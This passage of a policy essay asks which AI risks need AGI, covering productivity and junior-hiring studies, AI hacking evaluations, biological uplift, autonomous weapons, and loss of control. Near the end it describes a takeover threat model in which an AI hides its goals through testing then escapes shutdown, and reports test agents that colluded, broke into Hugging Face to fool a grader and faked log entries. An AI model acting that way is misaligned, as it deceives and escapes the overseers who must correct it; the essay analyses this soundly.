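| Tasks AI could affect, by value | 20% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Proportion of those where firms use it | 23% | 22% | 100% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in total cost | 14% | 12% | 27% |
| Productivity gain | 0.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |

The cautious column assumes that only firms already using AI benefit, and bases their labour saving on the 30% rise in software releases (with 30% more releases from the same labour, each release takes 23% less). The high column assumes that the consultancy estimate, at its midpoint of 55%, is right for every firm in half the economy, and that workers there double their output as the developers did. The high column is generous because it treats a pull request as a finished product and programmers as typical workers. The cautious column may be too low because the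 Census figure gives the same weight to a corner shop as to a bank.

If the gains take ten years to arrive, the cautious inputs add about 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to notice. The high inputs add about 0.7 points, which would nearly double American productivity growth, since by this measure it has been roughly 1% a year or less in recent decades. That would make pensions and public debt easier to afford, and how to share the gains would be well worth debating. But it would be far less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from an intelligence explosion. A century of growth at 1% a year raises productivity by 170%, while the high inputs add about 7% over the decade.

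The formula leaves out that kind of acceleration. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu sets aside the channels that matter most, above all AI's effect on research. According to the post, productivity growth could double, even without anything more dramatic, if deep learning let more scientific fields make progress by spending money on computing. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the formula covers all of AI's effects. The doubling is only a possibility, however, and whether AI is already speeding up research enough to affect growth is a separate question.

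The formula can also overstate gains, because it treats the value of each task as fixed. When AI makes code very cheap, coding becomes a smaller part of what software costs, so each further saving on it matters less. Correcting for this would hardly change the cautious estimate but would probably lower the high one.

### Fewer first jobs

Modest gains in output could still come with large losses for particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Overall employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even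 in the group most exposed to AI.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer workers in this age group than if their employment had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations (89/110 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

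Firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI, and much less where people work through tasks with it. The declines were also largest in the states that use AI most. These patterns are consistent with AI being the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as proof of the cause.

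Some of the researchers' own checks weaken that explanation. The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so part of their relative decline since 2020 was a return to normal, though they were back at their old position by late 2022 and have kept falling. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. A large national survey for 2022 to 2024 also shows a gap of only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, so the pattern is most believable for office work, and the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

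Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, and managers find it harder to supervise and teach a beginner over a video call. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested both explanations on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work both predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When the same model includes both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

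The timing also supports their case. The newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in relative terms in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their payroll records as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain. Lambert and Schindler say their evidence covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. The gap in the payroll records kept growing into 2026. Remote work may well have started the decline and AI prolonged it, but studies that compare occupations will struggle to separate the two effects because both fall on the same occupations.

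Comparing firms works better, provided that something unrelated to hiring decides which of them adopt AI. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which firms review their software purchases. Firms set these dates in advance, so they have little to do with how many people a firm wants to hire. The study measured what happened when firms adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in a sample of 5,414 multinationals that employ 38% of America's programmers.

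After a year, firms that adopted Copilot because of a review were hiring 29% fewer technical workers each quarter. The drop was mostly in the junior roles that involve the most coding. Departures and the total number of technical staff didn't change. A year of lower hiring has little effect on the total, since a firm with 100 programmers that usually hires four a quarter would hire about three, and would be only four or five people short by the end of the year. But if hiring stayed that low for a decade, the change would be very large.

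This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring, because software contract reviews don't cause people to start working from home, so a shift to remote work is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence applies to programmers at large firms and to an early kind of tool.

By contrast, NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the heaviest users are hiring more than anyone else. But growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of AI were already hiring more people before Copilot existed, a bias that would produce a result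 like Ramp's.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is unlikely to be the cause of the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. That seems right for youth unemployment as a whole, but AI may still be having a smaller effect on a few kinds of office work.

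New firms could also make up for some of the missing jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* is about why job losses show up before job creation. It uses American records from 1978 onwards to separate employment at existing firms from employment at firms founded later. The ADP study follows a fixed set of mostly large firms, so it would miss a graduate who joins a startup. Its results barely change when firms can enter and leave the sample, but few of ADP's clients are very small businesses.

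AI has probably made it harder for junior programmers to get a first job, and may be doing the same in other office work. It has not caused widespread unemployment. Job losses could still erode public trust, but most of them haven't happened.

### Who gets the money

The consultancy with 100 employees also shows how the gains could go to different people. Say it earns £10 million a year, of which £6 million is pay and the rest goes to its owners. AI lets it do the same work with 80 people, which cuts pay to £4.8 million, and the AI subscription costs £0.2 million. If the firm keeps its prices, the owners are £1 million better off and the workers' share falls from 60% to 48%. If competitors force it to pass on the whole saving, its clients pay £9 million, the owners gain nothing and the workers' share still falls, to 53%. If only one company sells AI good enough for the job, that company can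 raise the subscription price and keep most of the £1 million.

Labour's share of income is the proportion of a country's income that goes to workers. Automation tends to lower it, because money that once paid a worker now goes to whoever owns the machine. It recovers if people find new work that machines can't do, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Acemoglu expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour, but to do little for growth. Labour's share also affects who has political influence, since a government that depends on taxing wages has a strong reason to care whether people have jobs.

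None of the hiring studies can show whether labour's share has fallen, because payroll records don't include profits. They find that base pay has barely changed by age or by exposure to AI, but their figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. A smaller shift in pay may be under way between groups of workers. *Practice Makes Perfect* (October 2026) finds that in the most exposed occupations, education has added less to pay since ChatGPT came out, while experience has added more early in a career and less later on. If this lasts, the gains among workers will go to people who got a first job in time to gain experience.

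Existing policy mostly protects people who already have jobs. A 1988 American law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In 2024 Singapore gave every citizen aged 40 or over a S$4,000 training credit. These measures may be sensible, but they don't help a 22-year-old who has never been hired. Stricter dismissal rules might make things worse for her, because employers have more reason to hesitate about hiring a beginner if they can't easily let people go.

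Tax law can also affect hiring, sometimes unintentionally. In 2022 a change in American tax law stopped companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they paid them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this change as a possible reason for weak hiring in technology. It can't explain much of their result, which stays about the same when they exclude computing jobs.

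Lambert and Schindler regard their finding as good news, because managers can learn to train people in remote or partly remote teams. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls this "a much more manageable problem" than mass displacement by AI. Lambert and Schindler think much more drastic policies would be needed if AI turned out to be the main cause.

Some policies make sense whether AI or remote work is to blame for weaker hiring of young workers. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the training, but a rival can then hire her away, so firms take on fewer beginners than would be best for everyone. This problem existed before ChatGPT and the pandemic, and a subsidy for apprenticeships or first jobs would help to correct it in either case. A tax on AI would help young workers only if AI is to blame. Otherwise, it would sacrifice some productivity without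 helping them. Governments considering such a tax should first find out which firms use AI and what happens to their hiring, and tax offices already have the hiring data.

### Which part of abundance needs AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse's challenge of abundance is partly an opportunity, so the test has to cover the best outcome as well as the worst. The mechanism is already operating, though weakly. AI saves labour on some valuable tasks, someone keeps the savings, and some young programmers seem to be worse off as a result. That is enough to justify helping people get their first jobs and collecting better statistics now, whatever anyone believes about AGI.

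The gains from AI grow as it improves, even short of AGI. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%, and the agents that followed brought the total increase to 180%. The output that reaches users grows much more slowly while people have to check the work, and releases rose by only 30%. The harm to beginners could grow faster than the benefit to everyone else, because a firm can stop hiring juniors as soon as AI can do their tasks, even if the rest of its business hasn't sped up. Much larger job losses could come before AGI if AI becomes reliable enough to review its own work, because the need for human review now limits both the gains and the losses.

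Radical abundance needs AGI or something close to it. In the weak-link formula, output can grow without limit only when human effort is no longer essential, which means that machines do nearly everything people do. As long as some necessary work requires people, that work becomes more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper, and those who can do it have bargaining power. The condition that allows unlimited growth therefore also produces the worst outcome, because once no necessary work requires people, most people's income depends on what they own or what a government gives them. Proposals to give every citizen a stake in AI companies, or to replace wages with a guaranteed income, are mainly responses to that situation. A government that expects AGI in 2050 can study them without hurrying to adopt them.

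Hiring juniors matters more if AGI comes late, because today's beginners are the experienced engineers, lawyers and accountants of the 2040s. If AGI arrives in 2029, it hardly matters that firms skipped a few years of training, since machines will soon do the senior work too. If it arrives in 2045, a 22-year-old who couldn't get a first job in 2026 will be 41, and for most of the years in between, firms will have needed people with the experience she missed to check what their AI produces.

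## Cyber attacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons

The need for humans to check AI's work limits its economic gains much more than it limits attackers. A software company reviews code before releasing it because bad code would lose it customers, but a criminal whose AI fails to break into one company can try another. An AI system may therefore be reliable enough for cybercrime even if it is too unreliable to do a programmer's job.

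Attackers need more than a capable model, and how much more depends on the weapon. Hacking happens almost entirely in software, where AI is strongest. A biological weapon requires materials and skilled laboratory work, and a drone army requires factories. These requirements largely determine how much danger AI can add before AGI.

### Measuring AI's ability to hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles that each involve a single skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

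A real attack involves dozens of steps in the right order, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", or simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no defenders, the models began with access to it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but didn't claim that it could beat good defences.

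AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that helps British organisations defend themselves against cyber attacks. The network had several layers of security and no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

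| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (no defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
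| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. The runs were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

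The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but nobody monitored the network or responded to intrusions, and one important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur also reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details.

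In other ways, real companies may be easier targets. The NCSC thinks many of them have weaker security than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

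His point about security teams has some independent support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. If that holds for other models, organisations that watch their networks closely still have a good chance of stopping an attack, while those that rely only on keeping attackers out have a worse chance than before.

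AISI has also estimated how fast hacking ability is growing. It uses time horizons, as METR does, but requires success 80% of the time instead of 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's November 2025 estimate as a doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

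These figures are strong evidence of rapid growth but not of any particular rate, so they shouldn't be extrapolated far. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests couldn't measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits how much text each model can process, to keep results comparable over the years, which understates what the newest models can do.

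### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each attack. It also made serious mistakes. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* mentions that the AI invented usernames and passwords, and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. Like the programmers, the spies therefore needed somebody to check what the AI produced. This account comes from the company whose product they used, and it gave outsiders little technical detail to verify the account.

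A year later, such attacks were no longer unusual. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Many of the attackers used software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools and adjust its plan as it goes. This software began as a way for companies to test their own security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one security firm found it running on 8,105 machines, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

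The attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and leaked login details. The NCSC said that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals had lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which can do a lot of damage without any new skill. If a criminal has a 1% chance of getting into each company he tries, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the expected number of break-ins from one to 100.

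There is less evidence about AI's share of the total harm. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. These figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

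Single cases can be just as hard to interpret. In late November 2026, an attack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take services offline. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government had not named the tools or finished its investigation. According to Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, the department kept paying pensions and benefits and had found no evidence that personal data was stolen. The disruption was serious but far short of the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

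### Whether defenders gain as much

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved this level for models that could, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular thought that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two assessments may use "hardened" differently. Either way, the label is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and another company could test the same model and rate it one level lower.

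The classification obliged OpenAI to add safeguards before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one in eight would work. The safeguard therefore depends on OpenAI noticing and banning people who keep trying.

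Such safeguards do little for open-weight models, since anyone who has the model can remove them. In 2025 the best open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking. By mid-2026 AISI measured the gap at four to seven months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. That may be too confident, because AISI warned that its comparison couldn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. If he is right, the safeguards on closed models give defenders about a year to prepare, and that year would end long before AGI arrived in the 2030s.

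Defenders can use the same models. AISI used several of them to check its own research platform and found that every one discovered problems worth fixing. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument that such tools favour defenders.

However, defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, points out that they must avoid breaking the systems they protect. A criminal can let an AI agent try anything, but a hospital that let an agent change its network freely might lose access to patient records, so its managers will want meetings, tests and legal advice first. Chismon thinks automated defence might fall behind automated attack for this reason, and suggests starting with AI that advises staff but doesn't act by itself.

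The balance probably differs between organisations. A large technology company with good engineers can find and fix its flaws within hours, while a small council with 15-year-old software and no security staff may learn about its flaws from an attacker. The NCSC advises organisations to keep unnecessary systems off the internet, patch quickly, protect administrators' accounts and practise recovering from backups. Haigh admits that none of this is new. His colleague Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The same article lists £60 million for the first phase of a national cyber defence system and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy. Helping the small council replace its software might do more good than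 either, but the work is dull and needs funding.

Cyber attacks depend less on AGI than the other two weapons do. AI already helps attackers, and each recent generation of models has been able to carry out more of an attack alone. Even an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid wouldn't require AGI. Developers also can't easily leave hacking out of their models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks the skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of models becoming better at programming and more autonomous. If AI becomes a much better tool over the next 20 years without becoming AGI, it will probably become a much better hacking tool too.

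### Biological weapons

In biology the usual measure is uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools available without it. Tests of knowledge suggest that it could be large. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on such tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach. But knowing how a procedure works is a different skill from carrying it out, and a chatbot can't do the physical work.

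In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory tasks. The trial had 153 participants. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

With 153 people split almost equally, those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

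They also looked at individual tasks, where the data are more informative because more people succeeded. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. They also chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real pattern.

Small advantages can also multiply. Suppose a project needs three tasks in a row, and AI helps equally and independently with each. If AI makes success at each task 1.4 times as likely, it makes finishing the project 2.7 times as likely. At the low end of the interval, finishing would be 0.4 times as likely, and at the high end 18 times. We can't tell from the trial which of these figures is closest to the truth.

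If mid-2025 chatbots had enabled half of all novices to finish, the trial would have shown it clearly. Its result is therefore evidence against the claim that any determined amateur could now make a virus with a chatbot's help. But an effect too small for this trial to detect could still be dangerous, because a single successful attacker might start an epidemic.

We also can't infer from the trial how much later models would help. According to British government figures, AI systems in 2025 completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by the end of 2026 the best ones were taking over hardened networks. AI's usefulness in biology may not have grown as fast, since better reasoning doesn't improve anyone's manual skill in the lab. Still, a model that could reliably explain from a photograph why an experiment failed would be much more useful to a beginner than one that only describes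 the procedure. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with models from 2026, and doing so would be well worth the money.

Well-resourced actors may be a greater worry than novices. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones that could be far more destructive (CB-2). In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of weapon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

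This is compatible with the trial. A beginner may fail because her cells die, whatever advice a chatbot gives her. A trained team with a good laboratory can keep cells alive but may lack ideas or specialised knowledge, which AI can supply. However, Anthropic is judging its own model, and outsiders can't fully check its statement, partly because publishing detailed tests could help an attacker.

Safeguards in this field delay misuse more than they prevent it. The British government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation, but that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers of open-weight protein models can leave dangerous data out of the training. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked without making the models worse for other uses,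 but that further training might undo it.

Physical defences don't have this weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen buyers of the materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect and track new pathogens. It warns that without very substantial preparation, the release of one engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth, an outcome that doesn't require AGI.

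Biological weapons are therefore a harder case than hacking. We have good reason to think that AI helps some people, but weak evidence about how much. The danger from beginners may level off until something other than AI teaches them laboratory skills, while the danger from experts could keep growing with every model. Governments can act before this is settled, because cleaner indoor air and early detection also protect people from natural pandemics.

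### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Whoever switches it on may not know exactly what, when or where it will hit. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that many military drones aren't autonomous, because a pilot makes these decisions remotely, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

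The armies fighting in Ukraine have a strong practical reason to hand over part of the decision to AI. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch towards a target the pilot has chosen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the proportion of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to about 1.3, so no side in a war will readily give up this guidance.

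AI can also choose targets for weapons that are not autonomous. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts examined every target independently. If the officers were right, a treaty that required only human approval would permit such strikes, even though the system made most of the decision.

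We know less about autonomous weapons than about hacking, because no equivalent of AISI tests them in public. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* mentions concern about autonomous features in weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. An investigator may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target, and armies have little reason to disclose it.

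Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one of the three could block a decision because the convention works by consensus. Several formal meetings that week were also cancelled because of Russia's objections over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

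The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

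The secretary-general's hope was never very realistic, given the consensus rule. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. The mine treaty has probably saved many lives, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it, and several countries near Russia decided to leave in 2025 when they felt threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would have the same problems, and they would be worse because drones have become more important to most armies than mines.

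Governments could still use the two years to agree on how the laws of war apply to a drone that has lost contact with its pilot. Those laws already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals may get hold of weapons that target people. The American, Russian and Israeli governments all have reason to fear this, so preventing it might be a better place to start than limiting their own armies.

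Autonomous weapons are a pressing problem even without AGI. Armies already use partly autonomous ones, and each improvement in recognising targets gives them another reason to remove the pilot. If AGI comes in 2045, the rules diplomats negotiate today would apply to about 20 years of wars between armies that use AI short of AGI, so it is worth taking the time to get the major powers to join.

### The paper's worst cases

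Most of the worst cases on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of destructive technologies are far beyond any of this. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth.

| Worst case | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of insect-sized armed drones | larger armed drones with some autonomy; unarmed flying robots the size of a bumblebee | tiny drones that can carry a weapon, fly far enough and find people without help |
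| Atomically precise manufacturing | living cells, which already assemble molecules this way; early attempts to re-engineer their parts | a machine that can build almost any stable structure |
| Nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's | about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the 1980s | an economy large enough to build them, and governments that want to |

Of these cases, atomically precise manufacturing depends most on an intelligence explosion. Researchers might slowly develop the technology without AGI, but no government needs rules for it this decade if AGI is far away.

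Factories already make more than a billion smartphones a year, so they could probably make billions of small drones without an industrial revolution. The obstacles are batteries, miniature motors and software that works without a radio link, and wars like the one in Ukraine give armies a reason to work on all three. A swarm large enough to kill everyone in a town could plausibly be built before AGI, though one large enough to kill all of humanity may never be. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that building a swarm currently costs much less than protecting people from one, so developing cheap defences against small drones deserves funding now.

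Nuclear arsenals could also grow without AGI. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of those 70,000 warheads with Cold War economies and computers, and treaties and political decisions have since caused much of the decline. A government that wants to prevent a return to that number has to work on arms control whatever it thinks about AI. But the hundredfold or thousandfold increases that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would require an economy vastly enlarged by robots, so people who expect AGI in 2050 can leave that risk to later policymakers.

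## Loss of control, digital minds and space: whether these need AGI

An AI takeover, the first challenge on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, differs from the use of AI by hackers and armies because the AI itself acts against the people who are supposed to control it. Knott left takeover out of his five challenges, along with space governance and the challenge of AI agents and digital minds. His only explanation is that the challenges don't all apply equally in a world without AGI. He was largely right to leave out space and the worst forms of takeover, but agents already cause legal and practical problems that don't depend on AGI.

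### Why the takeover argument assumes AI that outsmarts people

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* outlines the usual argument that people could lose control of AI. Many advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and developers may fail to make those goals compatible with human interests. A system with incompatible goals would achieve more of them if people couldn't correct it or switch it off. It might therefore behave well throughout training and testing, then copy itself to other computers and disable whatever could shut it down.

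That plan works only if the system can beat the people watching it. At present, evaluators look for bad behaviour, and developers train it away or withdraw the model. Evaluators would probably catch a system less capable than they are. Even if it escaped, the governments and companies that own the power stations and chip factories it depends on would fight back once they knew. The paper therefore assumes that AI systems can outsmart humans and that their combined cognitive abilities dwarf humanity's.

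A system doesn't strictly need to be AGI to outsmart its evaluators. It could be very good at hacking and deception but unable to run a hospital, and thousands of copies working together could make up for some of each copy's weaknesses. People might also help by giving a system destructive goals, as somebody did with ChaosGPT, an agent built soon after GPT-4 came out. ChaosGPT did no damage, but a more capable version might.

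But keeping power would be harder for an AI than seizing it. The AI would have to keep the electricity on and replace broken chips for years, which means either doing nearly all the work people do or controlling enough people to do it. A lasting takeover therefore seems to need AGI or something close to it.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

AI agents can take unauthorised actions without being AGI, and several did in 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates such incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and what it did to avoid detection.

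The attack on Hugging Face began with a hacking test at OpenAI. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them got in touch through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

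Within hours the agents could work out the hidden text for any task. But they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read the logs of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the grader worked. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

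About 7% of the logs the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, a person reading those logs would have seen the same false entries as the grader.

Wijk and his two colleagues, from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, so they didn't assess the company's safeguards or how training had produced that behaviour. They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release.

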